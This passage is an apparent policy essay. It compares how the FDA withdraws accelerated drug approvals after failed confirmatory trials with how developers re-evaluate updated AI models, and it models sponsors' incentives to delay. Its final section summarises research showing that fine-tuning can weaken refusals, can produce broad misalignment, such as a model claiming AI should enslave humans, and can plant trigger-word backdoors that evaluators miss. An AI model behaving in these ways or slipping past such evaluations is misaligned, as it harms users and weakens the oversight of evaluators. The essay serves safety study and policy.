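In February 2011, FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection for women who were pregnant with one baby and had previously given birth prematurely. An earlier trial had found fewer premature births among women who took it. The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, was meant to show that their babies were also healthier.

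PROLONG enrolled its first patient in November 2009, more than a year before the approval, and held its last study visit in October 2018, according to Contemporary OB/GYN's *PROLONG study contradicts earlier findings*. The trial would therefore have met FDA's current requirement that enrolment begin before approval, yet it took almost nine years. It included 1,708 women. *Progesterone supplementation does not PROLONG pregnancy in women at risk* reports that 11.0% of those who received the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on placebo. The babies' health did not differ significantly between the groups either.

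An advisory committee split over the drug in 2019. Five of its six practising obstetricians wanted to keep it on sale and collect more data, according to MDedge (2020). FDA's drug centre decided to seek withdrawal anyway. The official who presided over the hearing, Witten (2023), in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*, gives most of the dates that followed:

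- 5 October 2020: the drug centre proposes withdrawal.
- 14 October 2020: the sponsor requests a hearing and asks for 30 more days to send its evidence.
- 4 December 2020: the sponsor sends the evidence.
- 18 August 2021: FDA grants the hearing. The acting commissioner has stepped aside because of earlier involvement with Makena, so the chief scientist signs the letter.
- August 2021 to October 2022: the two sides dispute which documents to hand over, while Witten settles the questions for the committee and finds experts to sit on it.
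- 17 to 19 October 2022: the hearing takes place.
- 19 January 2023: Witten reports to the commissioner, and both sides get until 6 March to comment.
- April 2023: the commissioner and chief scientist withdraw the approval, with immediate effect.

After receiving the sponsor's evidence, FDA took more than eight months to agree to a hearing and another 14 to hold it. Two weeks before the hearing, the agency had still not named who would make the final decision. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Still Hasn't Decided Who Will Be Final Arbiter* suggested that this was because the dispute had gone on so long and the leadership had changed several times.

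Covis had bought the company that held the approval when FDA made its proposal. It argued that PROLONG had failed because it enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States. At the hearing, Chari (2022) presented Covis's compromise in *Proposed Path Forward While Makena Remains on the Market*. Covis would restrict the label to women at higher risk, stop promoting the drug and run a new trial, and Makena would stay on sale for the four to six years the trial needed.

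FDA reviewers tested the company's explanation by looking for a larger effect among higher-risk women in both trials and found little evidence of one. PROLONG had also enrolled nearly four times as many women as the first trial. The committee voted 15 to 0 that PROLONG had not verified a benefit, and 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale during another study.

Committee members disagreed about how withdrawing Makena would affect a new trial. One feared that women would refuse to join a study of a drug that FDA had taken off the market. But the patient representative thought that if Makena were on sale, she would find a way to get it rather than let a trial assign her to a group at random.

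By March 2023, Covis had stopped trying to keep the drug on the market and was asking for an orderly wind-down (Medthority, *Covis Pharma Group has requested an orderly wind-down*, 2023).

### Pepaxto

Oncopeptides won accelerated approval for Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide) on 26 February 2021. The approval covered patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, who had already had at least four treatments. In a trial without a comparison group, 23.7% of 97 such patients had responded to the drug.

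The confirmatory trial, OCEAN, produced results ten weeks later. It compared Pepaxto with an established drug in 495 patients. Patients on Pepaxto went a median of 6.9 months without progression, compared with 4.9 months on the other drug, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their median survival was shorter, at 19.7 months compared with 25.0. That difference could also have been due to chance, but it was large enough to raise the fear that Pepaxto was shortening lives.

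FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) records most of what happened next:

- 7 May 2021: the first OCEAN results reach FDA.
- 28 July 2021: FDA warns doctors and patients of a higher risk of death.
- 22 October 2021: Oncopeptides stops US sales at FDA's request and asks the agency to withdraw the approval. FDA cancels an advisory committee meeting planned for the following week.
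- 13 January 2022: Oncopeptides takes its request back.
- 22 September 2022: the committee meets after all, and votes 14 to 2 that the balance of benefit and risk is unfavourable.
- December 2022: FDA again asks the company to withdraw the drug, as Nguyen notes in *The Role of Confirmatory Trials After Accelerated Approval*. Congress passes its reform the same month.
- 7 July 2023: FDA makes its formal proposal.
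- 2 October 2023: an official who took no part in the proposal hears both sides by video.
- 23 February 2024: the approval ends.

The company's main defence was a reanalysis. After seeing the results, it reclassified 29 patients in the comparison group as having got worse, although nobody had confirmed that they had. This made the difference in progression statistically significant, at 1.9 months. FDA replied that the agreed trial plan did not allow the change, and that the survival figures looked just as bad afterwards.

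FDA took only seven and a half months from proposal to decision. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) notes that this was the first use of the new expedited procedure. But the approval had lasted 33 and a half months after the bad result, longer than Avastin's did. Patients were protected sooner because sales ended five and a half months after the result. Oncopeptides then had more than two years to argue its case while no US pharmacy sold the drug. An AI developer could likewise take version 2 of a model out of service while disputing a failed test.

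### Where the time went

The table gives the length of each stage to the nearest half month. For Makena, the first stage begins at the last study visit, so it includes the time the sponsor needed to analyse the data.

| Stage | Avastin | Makena | Pepaxto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result to proposal | 13 | 24 | 26 |
| Proposal to hearing | 6.5 | 24.5 | 3 |
| Hearing to decision | 4.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Proposal to decision | 11 | 30 | 7.5 |
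| Result to decision | 24 | 54 | 33.5 |

Accounts of these cases, including that of Kaltenboeck and colleagues, usually give the time from FDA's proposal to withdraw approval to its final decision. That figure omits more than half the delay for Avastin and more than three-quarters of it for Pepaxto. In the months before a proposal, FDA reads the data, convenes a committee and tries to persuade the sponsor to withdraw the drug voluntarily. With Pepaxto, that attempt added 11 months because FDA cancelled a committee meeting in response to a promise that the company then broke. The 2022 reform set no deadline for this stage.

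The reform probably did shorten the wait for a hearing, but one case is weak evidence. Comparing it with Makena also makes the reform look more effective than comparing it with Avastin, which went from proposal to hearing in six and a half months under the old rules. FDA had already put Pepaxto before its advisory committee ahead of the proposal, so it didn't need to convene the committee again, and because sales had stopped, the company had less to gain from delay. The last stage hardly changed, taking about five months in every case.

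A sponsor that agrees to withdraw avoids the formal stages. Gilead's Trodelvy (sacituzumab govitecan) had accelerated approval for urothelial cancer, which mostly affects the bladder. In May 2024, Gilead announced that the drug had failed to lengthen survival in a trial for that disease. About five months later, after discussions with FDA, it announced that it was withdrawing the indication.

### When FDA did not propose withdrawal

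FDA does not always try to end a drug's approval after a disappointing trial. Ocaliva (obeticholic acid) received accelerated approval in 2016 for primary biliary cholangitis, a chronic liver disease. By 2024, the confirmatory evidence had not shown that the drug reduced deaths or liver transplants, and some patients had suffered serious liver injuries. A comparison with the records of untreated patients favoured the drug, but this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

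An advisory committee voted that the data did not support full approval of Ocaliva, and FDA refused to convert the drug's accelerated approval to a full one. FDA left the accelerated approval in place while it considered more data, with no deadline for a decision. The European Commission revoked the drug's conditional authorization in 2024. Ocaliva stayed on sale in the US until 2025, when FDA found further safety problems and halted clinical trials, and the sponsor, Intercept, agreed to FDA's request to withdraw it.

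In 2023, FDA granted accelerated approval to Elevidys, Sarepta's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for young children who could still walk. Duchenne is an inherited disease that destroys boys' muscles. FDA later converted that to full approval even though the confirmatory trial failed. Treated children improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and children on placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some secondary measures, such as the time a child took to stand up, looked better, but the trial was not designed to support conclusions from them.

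Parents and patient groups said that such gains mattered to them, and FDA accepted this as grounds for full approval in children who could walk. It also granted a new accelerated approval for patients who no longer could. Expedited withdrawal applies only to accelerated approvals, so by granting full approval FDA gave up that power over the larger part of its earlier accelerated approval.

Several patients then died of acute liver failure. FDA, under new leadership, demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the drug, but it neither proposed a withdrawal nor followed the steps in its own guidance. Families protested, and the agency let treatment resume for patients who could walk. A quick stop is easy to defend when patients are dying of a suspected side effect, but FDA had given families no warning or chance to comment. It then had to settle in public, within weeks, questions that would have come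 up beforehand under a procedure.

Sarepta's older drug for the same disease, Exondys 51 (eteplirsen), shows how an approval can last without any failed result. The drug is meant to restore dystrophin, a protein that patients lack. Key FDA staff thought a benefit was reasonably likely only if patients reached at least 10% of the normal level. In the trials, patients reached less than 1% and showed no improvement in how far they could walk in six minutes. FDA still approved the drug in 2016, after a sharp internal dispute.

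Sarepta missed the deadline for confirmatory data on Exondys 51 and was still selling the drug in April 2026, when Kaltenboeck and colleagues published their review. In November 2025, the company reported trial results for two related drugs, and neither made a significant difference to patients' ability to climb stairs after 96 weeks. Sarepta said it would still seek full approval for both. The first row of the table above could not be filled in for Exondys 51, because the delay it measures starts only when trial results are reported.

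### The case for a slow procedure

Regulators can reach different conclusions from the same trial. In the Avastin case, Health Canada agreed with FDA, but the European Medicines Agency (EMA) did not. EMA's *European Medicines Agency completes its review of Avastin used in breast cancer* concluded that the benefits of the drug with paclitaxel still outweighed the risks, because it delayed the cancer without shortening survival. The committee that writes an influential set of US treatment guidelines voted 24 to 0 to keep recommending the combination, although nine of the 27 members of its breast cancer panel received financial support from Genentech. In a survey of 564 participants, mostly cancer specialists, 48% rejected FDA's reason for withdrawal. OncLive's *FDA Confirms Decision to Withdraw Melphalan Flufenamide Approval in Multiple Myeloma* (2024) reported that Pepaxto also kept its European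 authorization after losing its American one.

Pazdur has defended judging each failure on its merits. In Pink Sheet's *Pazdur On Accelerated Approval*, he called automatic withdrawal a knee-jerk reaction and said that FDA should explain better why it sometimes doesn't withdraw a drug. His argument supports examining a failed trial carefully more than it supports taking two years to do so. The dispute over Avastin was largely about how much a few weeks without tumour growth are worth if patients do not live longer, and more time would not have settled that. Delay helps most when new evidence is due on a known date.

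Patients' reliance on a drug is a separate reason for caution. Around 450 people and organizations wrote to the FDA about Avastin, and most of the patients' groups at the hearing asked the agency to keep it. Some women called themselves "super-responders" and credited the drug with keeping them alive. Pazdur accepted in his memo that such patients might exist, but they could not be identified from the trials. Since the women also took chemotherapy, neither they nor their doctors could know which drug had helped.

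A woman whose cancer is stable has good reason to fear a change of treatment, whatever the average result. Pink Sheet's *How to Withdraw a Drug* pointed out that the 11-month procedure gave Genentech and FDA time to prepare for the change. Avastin also stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer without FDA's endorsement. Medicare and two large insurers planned to keep paying for it, while Blue Shield of California planned to stop, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Announces Bevacizumab Decision*. Women who wanted Makena had no such option once the remaining stock ran out.

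Patients' reliance on a drug is a reason to give time to those who already take it, but not to start new patients on it. Avastin and Makena remained approved for both groups until the day their approvals ended. More people also come to rely on a product the longer it stays on sale, so a regulator that waits out of concern for them will find it harder to act later.

Sponsors also have a right to be heard, which protects them against a regulator that has misread a trial or decided too soon. The hearings in these three cases did not change the outcome, and the committees were nearly unanimous, but the hearings may still have improved the decisions. FDA's reviewers had to test Covis's theory about high-risk women and publish their findings. The prospect of a public challenge may also keep the agency from bringing weak cases.

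Genentech asked for a hearing and argued that Avastin should keep its approval for as long as it was uncertain whether the drug helped. The FDA rejected this argument and called withdrawal "the essential counterpart to accelerated approval". If uncertainty were enough to keep a drug on the market, a sponsor could keep its approval indefinitely by running inconclusive trials.

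## Why a sponsor may gain from a slow confirmatory trial

Genentech, Covis and Oncopeptides had to defend their drugs after the trials failed. A sponsor whose trial is still running is in an easier position, because the drug is earning money and nobody can point to a bad result yet. A small model shows when a sponsor that cares only about money would want to prolong the trial.

### The value of one month's delay

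Suppose a drug earns its sponsor r a month under accelerated approval. The confirmatory trial fails with probability p, and failure ends the approval and the income. Success leads to conversion, which adds c a month because more doctors prescribe the drug or more insurers pay for it. The sponsor pays a penalty of f for each month the trial is late.

Now let the sponsor finish the trial a month later than it could have. If the trial fails, the sponsor has collected r for an extra month. If it succeeds, the sponsor has gone without c for that month. It pays f in both cases. On average, delay therefore pays when

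p·r > (1 − p)·c + f

If r = 10, p = 0.5 and c = 2, in millions of dollars, the extra month brings in 5 on average and costs 1 in lost conversion income, so delay is profitable as long as f is below 4. These amounts are the same every month, so a sponsor that gains from one month's delay will gain from another, and will keep delaying until its patent runs out or someone stops it.

Prompt testing pays when the drug is likely to succeed or when conversion is worth a lot. The table keeps r at 10.

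| Chance of failure (p) | Monthly gain from conversion (c) | Average gain from delay | Average loss from delay | Penalty at which delay stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 | None needed |
| 0.5 | 12 | 5 | 6 | None needed |

About a quarter of the accelerated cancer approvals that have reached an outcome ended in withdrawal. If a sponsor's drug carries that risk and there is no penalty for a late trial, conversion to regular approval must raise the sponsor's income from the drug by more than a third for prompt testing to earn more than delay.

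The model assumes that the sponsor controls the pace of the trial, that its income is steady, and that the trial costs the same whenever it is run. It also leaves out reputation and lawsuits, which would make delay less attractive. Sales don't end as soon as a trial fails, as the case histories showed, but the sponsor still has an incentive to delay. If withdrawal takes two years after a bad result, getting that result a month later still gives the sponsor another month of sales.

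### How much the sponsor earns while it waits

HHS OIG estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, its counterpart for people on low incomes, spent more than $18 billion between 2018 and 2021 on 18 drugs with overdue trials, an average of $250 million per drug per year. Much of this money may have been well spent, since an overdue trial can still succeed. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a narrower estimate that Medicare spent $224 million from 2017 to 2019 on ten cancer drugs for uses that later lost approval. The larger figure is the better guide to the incentive, because a sponsor collects r whether or not the drug works.

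Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm combined a high price with a high risk of failure. FDA's advisers had voted against ordinary approval, so in June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval instead, on the grounds that the drug cleared amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain. Biogen priced it at $56,000 a year. Companies have tested eight plaque-clearing antibodies in large randomized trials, and only two showed any sign of slowing mental decline. If that record is a rough guide, p is 0.75, and Biogen would gain from delay unless conversion at least quadrupled the drug's income.

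But a high price brings in little if insurers won't pay it. Medicare announced that it would cover antibodies of this kind only if further evidence was collected, a condition FDA's approval had not required Medicare to set. One private insurer, Independence Blue Cross, went further and refused to cover any drug for the first 18 months after accelerated approval. Refusing coverage reduces r, but it also keeps patients from getting the drugs that work.

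Sarepta's gene therapy Elevidys is a one-time treatment that costs $3.2 million per patient. At list price, the nearly 1,000 patients who have received it would have brought in about $3 billion, although some may have received it in trials and insurers may have paid less. The assumption of steady monthly income doesn't hold for such a treatment. A company may treat most of the existing patients soon after approval, so even a prompt bad result would cost it little, and nobody can undo the treatment.

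### How much conversion adds

Skydel, Egilman and colleagues (2022), in *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services*, followed public spending on drugs that received accelerated approval from 2012 to 2017. Among the 22 that had converted by the end of 2020, median yearly spending per drug rose from $35.0 million before conversion to $199.0 million after. If we take these figures at face value, c is almost five times r, and a sponsor would gain from delay only if its drug had more than an 82% chance of failing.

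The true effect of conversion is surely smaller. Sales of a new drug tend to grow in its first years anyway, as doctors get used to it and it is added to guidelines. Seventeen of the 22 drugs also gained approval for further uses, which brought in new patients. Median spending on the other five still roughly tripled, from $6.2 million to $18.0 million, but five drugs is a small sample, and the comparison still mixes the effect of conversion with ordinary growth. Sponsors of promising drugs probably do have a good commercial reason to finish their trials, but we can't tell from these figures how strong it is.

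### Trial costs, recruitment and deadlines

*Inducing Compliance with Post-Market Studies for Drugs under FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Xu, Zhao and Petruzzi, 2020) contains the published model closest to the inequality above. In its revenue formula, a sponsor gains from finishing early if its income under full approval, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds its provisional income. This is the inequality in reverse, with f set to zero. Unlike the simple version, the model also includes the money a sponsor must spend to recruit patients and the uncertain time FDA needs to withdraw the drug if the sponsor misses its deadline.

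They apply the model to midodrine (ProAmatine), a blood-pressure drug that FDA approved in 1996. They estimate sales of $19.8 million a year under provisional approval and $37 million under full approval, and a 75% to 85% chance of success. Even at 75%, delaying the confirmatory trial by a year would gain the sponsor about $5 million on average but lose it about $13 million. On revenue alone, the sponsor should have finished the trial quickly, but it was still unfinished two decades later.

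One explanation is that recruiting the roughly 405 patients cost too much and that FDA's threat to withdraw approval was too weak. Another is that the estimates overstate the gain from converting to full approval. They assume that full approval would have won midodrine all the sales of its only rival, and they base the chance of success on averages for new drugs and the opinion of one FDA official. The sponsor may have had better information. In 1996, the patent had about seven years left. Once it expired, the company had little to gain from a trial, but patients went on taking the drug. Medical Economics reports that the inspector general's total included $142 million of Medicare spending on midodrine, much of which probably went to makers of generic copies.

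Some of the model's results are less obvious:

- A sponsor either makes a serious effort or none at all, because a half-hearted trial costs money and is unlikely to finish in time.
- A deadline can be too short as well as too long. If it is too short, the sponsor gives up on meeting it. If it is too close to the end of the patent, success comes too late to be worth much.
- For a sponsor with very high trial costs, no deadline works.
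- A faster withdrawal procedure does the same job as a more promising drug, since both give the sponsor more reason to finish.

Because FDA can't see a sponsor's costs, it would offer a choice between a lower application fee with a short deadline and a higher fee with a long one. In the midodrine example, with an 85% chance of success, the sponsor has a 34.7% chance of running the trial under this scheme if FDA can't enforce withdrawal at all, and a 65.8% chance if withdrawal takes two years on average. Xu and colleagues had no data on trial costs and chose a range in which the sponsor's decision could go either way, so these percentages show the direction of the effect but aren't forecasts.

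Difficulty recruiting patients has also slowed confirmatory trials. FDA approved Folotyn (pralatrexate) for a rare lymphoma in 2009, before the confirmatory trials had started. Doctors began using the drug in standard care, which made it harder to find patients for a trial. The sponsor also failed to settle on a dose for the drug combination it had to test, and in 2019 the drug passed to another company. The current trial is due to finish in 2030, 21 years after approval. An outsider would struggle to distinguish a sponsor that wanted to delay from one that couldn't enrol patients.

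Sponsors faced little penalty for delay, so f in the model was close to zero. HCPLive quotes researchers who had studied trial deadlines and wrote that "drug manufacturers face few consequences for delays." The 2022 reform has probably raised f, because quicker withdrawal makes neglecting a trial more expensive.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

Delay is only one of the choices that a regulator has to influence. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, model a company that first decides how much to test a product and when to launch it. After the launch, evidence about the product keeps arriving, and bad news may lead to withdrawal. The company earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it launches immediately and never withdraws.

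The paper compares three remedies. Liability makes the company pay for as long as a harmful product stays on the market. Withdrawal powers let a regulator remove the product once the evidence against it is strong enough. Authorization also gives the regulator control over the launch.

The best remedy depends on how much a good product benefits people other than the company. If the company captures the whole benefit, full liability is enough, because the company then has the same gains and losses as society. If much of the benefit goes to others, as with a vaccine that slows an epidemic, liability deters companies from research that society wants. The regulator should then drop liability, rely on approval and withdrawal, and set the standards for both somewhat lower than it would if research didn't need encouragement. Henry and colleagues see this pattern in practice, where liability is important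 for aircraft but rare for drugs.

A lateness penalty applies to good and bad drugs alike, but liability of L a month applies only if the drug turns out to be bad, so the gain from delay in the inequality becomes p·(r − L). With r = 10, p = 0.5, c = 2 and no lateness penalty, delay stops being profitable when L reaches 8. Liability at that level deters delay as well as a penalty of 4 would, and the sponsor of a good drug pays nothing. However, courts would have to establish the harm, and a small company might go bankrupt before it paid.

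The model is better at explaining why a company would resist withdrawal than why confirmatory trials are slow. In the model, the company doesn't control how fast evidence arrives after launch, and bad news doesn't reduce its sales. Both assumptions are doubtful for drugs, because sponsors run the confirmatory trials and prescribing tends to fall after a trial fails.

### Persuading the regulator to wait

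*Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) does let the company choose what to test and when. A regulator decides when to recall a product, and the company wants a later recall than the regulator does. The company can't pay for more time or hide a test result, but it can choose not to test.

How the company uses that freedom depends on how much its interests differ from the regulator's. If it wants to keep selling almost regardless of the evidence, it runs no tests while the regulator is content to wait. When a recall looks close, it runs a weak test that will either strengthen the case for recall or reassure the regulator just enough to postpone it. The regulator gets information a little at a time, and on average is no better off for having it.

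A company that would itself want to withdraw a clearly bad drug can credibly promise to test it thoroughly later. The regulator then has a reason to wait, and it benefits from the information, though the information comes late. A company that is too biased to be believed can sometimes make the same promise by handing the trial to an outside contractor. Covis made a similar promise of better evidence when it offered to run a new trial if Makena stayed on sale, but the FDA turned it down.

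Orlov and colleagues support their account of drug makers only with anecdotes, so it shows what a rational company could do, not how often companies do it. The cohort studies don't settle how often it happens either. Weak drugs took longer to get a confirmatory result, as the inequality predicts, but that could also be because small benefits are harder to detect. Insurers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that they suspect some companies of holding back bad results. Manufacturers acknowledged the incentive but said the vast majority of companies act in good faith.

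### Tying the price to the evidence

If high provisional income causes the problem, an obvious remedy is to reduce it. Insurers want a drug's launch price to reflect how little is known about it. Several cited Oxbryta (voxelotor), a sickle cell drug that received accelerated approval in 2019 and cost about $93,000 a year after discounts. Pfizer withdrew it in 2024, after data showed that patients taking it had more of the painful crises the disease causes.

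Earlier proposals would have required rebates, or a price close to the cost of production, until the trial was complete. Kaltenboeck and colleagues, who wrote their 2026 review for the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), see several problems with this. Companies can raise the list price to make up for a rebate. The rule would also hurt a sponsor that finished its trial honestly and found no benefit. They propose instead:

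- Insurers should cover a drug only if its price is no higher than the expected value of its results for patients, and should consider changing the price as evidence arrives.
- Where the results are most uncertain, payment should depend on how patients actually do. Contracts should follow a standard template, with data collected centrally.
- Patients with no alternative treatment should pay no share of the cost, whether or not the drug has full approval. If only provisional drugs were exempt, sponsors would have another reason to put off conversion.

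In the model, the first proposal removes the sponsor's gain from delay by pricing the drug at its expected value. Suppose a drug would earn 12 a month if confirmed and nothing if it failed, and the chance of failure is 0.5. Its expected value is 6 a month. If insurers pay that, r is 6 and conversion adds another 6, so the sponsor's expected gain and expected loss from a month's delay are both 3. Because these cancel, any penalty for lateness makes prompt testing the better choice. This works only if the price rises after a successful trial, and Medicare and Medicaid payment rules currently limit such increases. The model also assumes a fixed number of patients, though a lower price might lead insurers to cover more.

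Zynteglo, a gene therapy for the blood disorder beta thalassemia, is an example of payment by results. Its maker proposed five yearly payments totalling $2.1 million. An ICER review found the arrangement cost-effective if the company returned 80% of the price for patients who still needed transfusions. Such contracts remain uncommon. They require tracking each patient for years, and an insurer can't recover money from a company that has gone out of business. Insurers would rather withhold payment until the results are in, but most manufacturers refuse.

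The industry's main reply is that small companies need early sales to pay for the confirmatory trial. Stealth BioTherapeutics shows how tight their finances can be. After FDA rejected its application for a drug to treat Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 living patients in the US, the company laid off 30% of its staff. It had planned to fund the confirmatory trials by selling a voucher for faster FDA review that it would receive on approval, so it couldn't easily start the trials beforehand.

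For a company like that, a lower provisional price could prevent the trial it was supposed to speed up. The reply is much weaker for Pfizer or Biogen. A small company may need the income more, but it may also have no other product to sell if the trial fails, which gives it a stronger motive to delay the result.

### What carries over to AI developers

An AI developer also earns money from a release before the testing is complete, and often controls the staff, access and computing power that the testing needs. But the evidence about sponsors' incomes and recruitment problems comes from the drug industry, and the conclusions about AI are inferred from how hosted services work.

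The biggest difference is that a developer can lose less from a failed test than a drug company does. A drug company loses all its income from that use of the drug, while a developer that replaces version 2 with version 1 keeps its customers and loses only the extra income from version 2. Suppose version 1 earns 9 a month, version 2 earns 10, and the chance of failure is 0.5. Delay is then worth 0.5 a month on average to the developer, compared with 5 to a drug company that earns 10 a month. A modest penalty could cancel the developer's gain. The developer gains more from delay if version 1 is far more expensive to run, or if competitors have improved so much that customers would leave rather than go back to it. A developer that has let users download version 2 can't withdraw it and return them to version 1.

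The reward for passing may also be smaller for an AI developer than for a drug company. A drug company gains from conversion partly because it loosens restrictions on promotion and reassures doctors. If an AI developer's customers can't tell provisional from full approval, or don't care, c is zero, and even a small gain from delay is enough to favor a slow trial. c would be above zero if hospitals or banks refused to use version 2 until it had passed.

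Evaluators of an AI model don't have to recruit patients, but they may depend on the developer for access. A late result might therefore be stronger evidence of the developer's priorities than a late drug trial is of a sponsor's.

A faulty product could damage an AI developer's reputation sooner than a drug company's. Users may notice within hours that a model has become less reliable, and many can switch to a competitor, whereas a patient usually can't tell whether a drug is working. This applies only to faults that users can see, so a model that gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 conversations could keep its reputation for a long time. AI developers might also face liability sooner if harm is easier to trace to a particular version, but that depends on the courts and on what records the developer keeps.

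Easy rollback also matters to the regulator. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study activities whose effects become known only once they are under way and which are hard to undo. They ask when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. Such a promise is harder to justify for a hosted model than for a merger, because returning users to version 1 may take minutes, while undoing a merger means taking a company apart.

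However, a drug's patent may last for years after approval, so its sponsor has time to profit from a confirmed benefit and still has sales to lose if the trial fails. An AI developer may replace version 2 of a model within months. If the re-evaluation lasts until version 3 is ready, the developer loses almost nothing from a bad result for version 2.

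## What tests and incidents show about updated AI models

Experiments show that updates can make a model less safe even when nobody intends it, which is why a developer's motive to delay a re-evaluation matters. Most of these experiments use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers fine-tune models to adapt them to a task or adjust their manner, so fine-tuning is a reasonable stand-in for an ordinary update. However, a developer that updates its own model will usually also add safety training, which many of the experiments leave out.

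### Harmless data can weaken safeguards

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models that had been trained by their developers to refuse harmful requests. Each model made a single pass through a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, with no harmful content. The researchers sent harmful requests to the models before and after fine-tuning, and had another model, GPT-4, rate the answers. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 rated highly harmful.

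| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a test that left out those topics would have made the models look safer than they were. Both models are now several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

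The effect has not gone away, though. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. They sent it 291 harmful requests in each language and used an automatic checker to flag unsafe answers. The flagged share rose from 5.2% to 17.9% in Korean, but they detected no change in English. The Korean rise was about as large when they left Korean out of the training data, so a team that tested only in English, or only in the languages it had trained on, could have missed it.

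Researchers made random changes to the model as large as the real update and detected no rise in flagged answers. The size of an update is therefore a poor guide to its risk.

### Narrow training can change unrelated behaviour

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code, an effect they call "emergent misalignment". It gave such answers to 20% of a set of selected questions, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

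Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the effect depends on the intent the answers seem to reveal, as well as on their content.

Evaluators could easily miss this kind of fault. The fine-tuned models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so they might have passed the kind of test that revealed the changes in the previous experiments. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the user's message, so evaluators who never used that word would have found nothing wrong.

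Later work suggests that the effect is real but less general than it first seemed. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, with two training runs each. Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and both were very large. The paper also points out that the 20% figure came from eight questions the original researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

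The two groups disagree about whether developers can avoid misalignment by ending the training early. Betley and colleagues tracked one 32-billion-parameter model through its training and doubted that stopping early would work. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it worked in five of seven affected runs, where the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before any significant misalignment appeared. Their evidence covers more models, but stopping early helps only developers that test for misalignment during training, because others can't know when to stop.

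Repairs need testing too. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. The repairs seemed quick, but most of that speed disappeared once they controlled for answer length. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of three repair methods that developers use. All three reduced misalignment, but some remained and appeared in response to certain prompts, including harmless ones.

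A developer also cannot rely on inspecting the training data. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate sequences of numbers, removed any with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. The second model could still become misaligned.

These tests and incidents show what an update can do, but they don't show how often ordinary updates go wrong. In several of the experiments, researchers deliberately chose bad data. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would have to follow a large group of real updates from release onwards, as the cohort studies did with drug approvals.

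### What a mathematical guarantee can cover

If a developer could prove that version 2 was still safe, it would not need to test it again. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, offer a limited proof of this kind. It concerns the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and works in three steps:

1. The developer chooses a measure, such as accuracy on a certain task, and the lowest score it will accept.
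2. Starting from version 1, an algorithm works out a range for each parameter, such that every model within those ranges meets the minimum.
3. The developer trains version 2 by any method it likes. If a parameter ends up outside its range, the developer moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

The guarantee holds whatever data the developer trained on, because it depends only on the final parameter values. The algorithm finds the ranges by calculating the worst output that any permitted model could give for each test case.

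Because the test cases are a sample, the result needs a safety margin. For a score between 0 and 1 and N independent test cases, the margin at 95% confidence is √(ln 20 / 2N), which is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 1.2 points for 10,000. To guarantee 90% accuracy at that confidence, a developer must therefore show that the worst model in the permitted region scores at least 93.9% on 1,000 cases.

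The certificate covers only the chosen measure, on the kind of data used to calculate it. A developer who certifies that a model still recognizes hate speech has proved nothing about the model's medical advice, or about how well version 2 does its new task. Version 1 must already meet the minimum. Any fault that the measure doesn't capture may remain or get worse. The method doesn't cover changes to the instructions, filters or search tools around a model, because they don't change its parameters.

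The method is also harder to use on larger networks, because the worst-case calculation becomes more conservative and the permitted ranges in the early layers may be too narrow to allow any useful change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested it on a small image network, on the final layer of a larger one, and on simple classifiers that used text representations from large language models. They did not certify an update to a whole language model. A developer might use such a certificate to shorten the re-evaluation of a hate-speech filter, but evaluators would still have to test a general assistant.

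### Comparing version 2 with version 1

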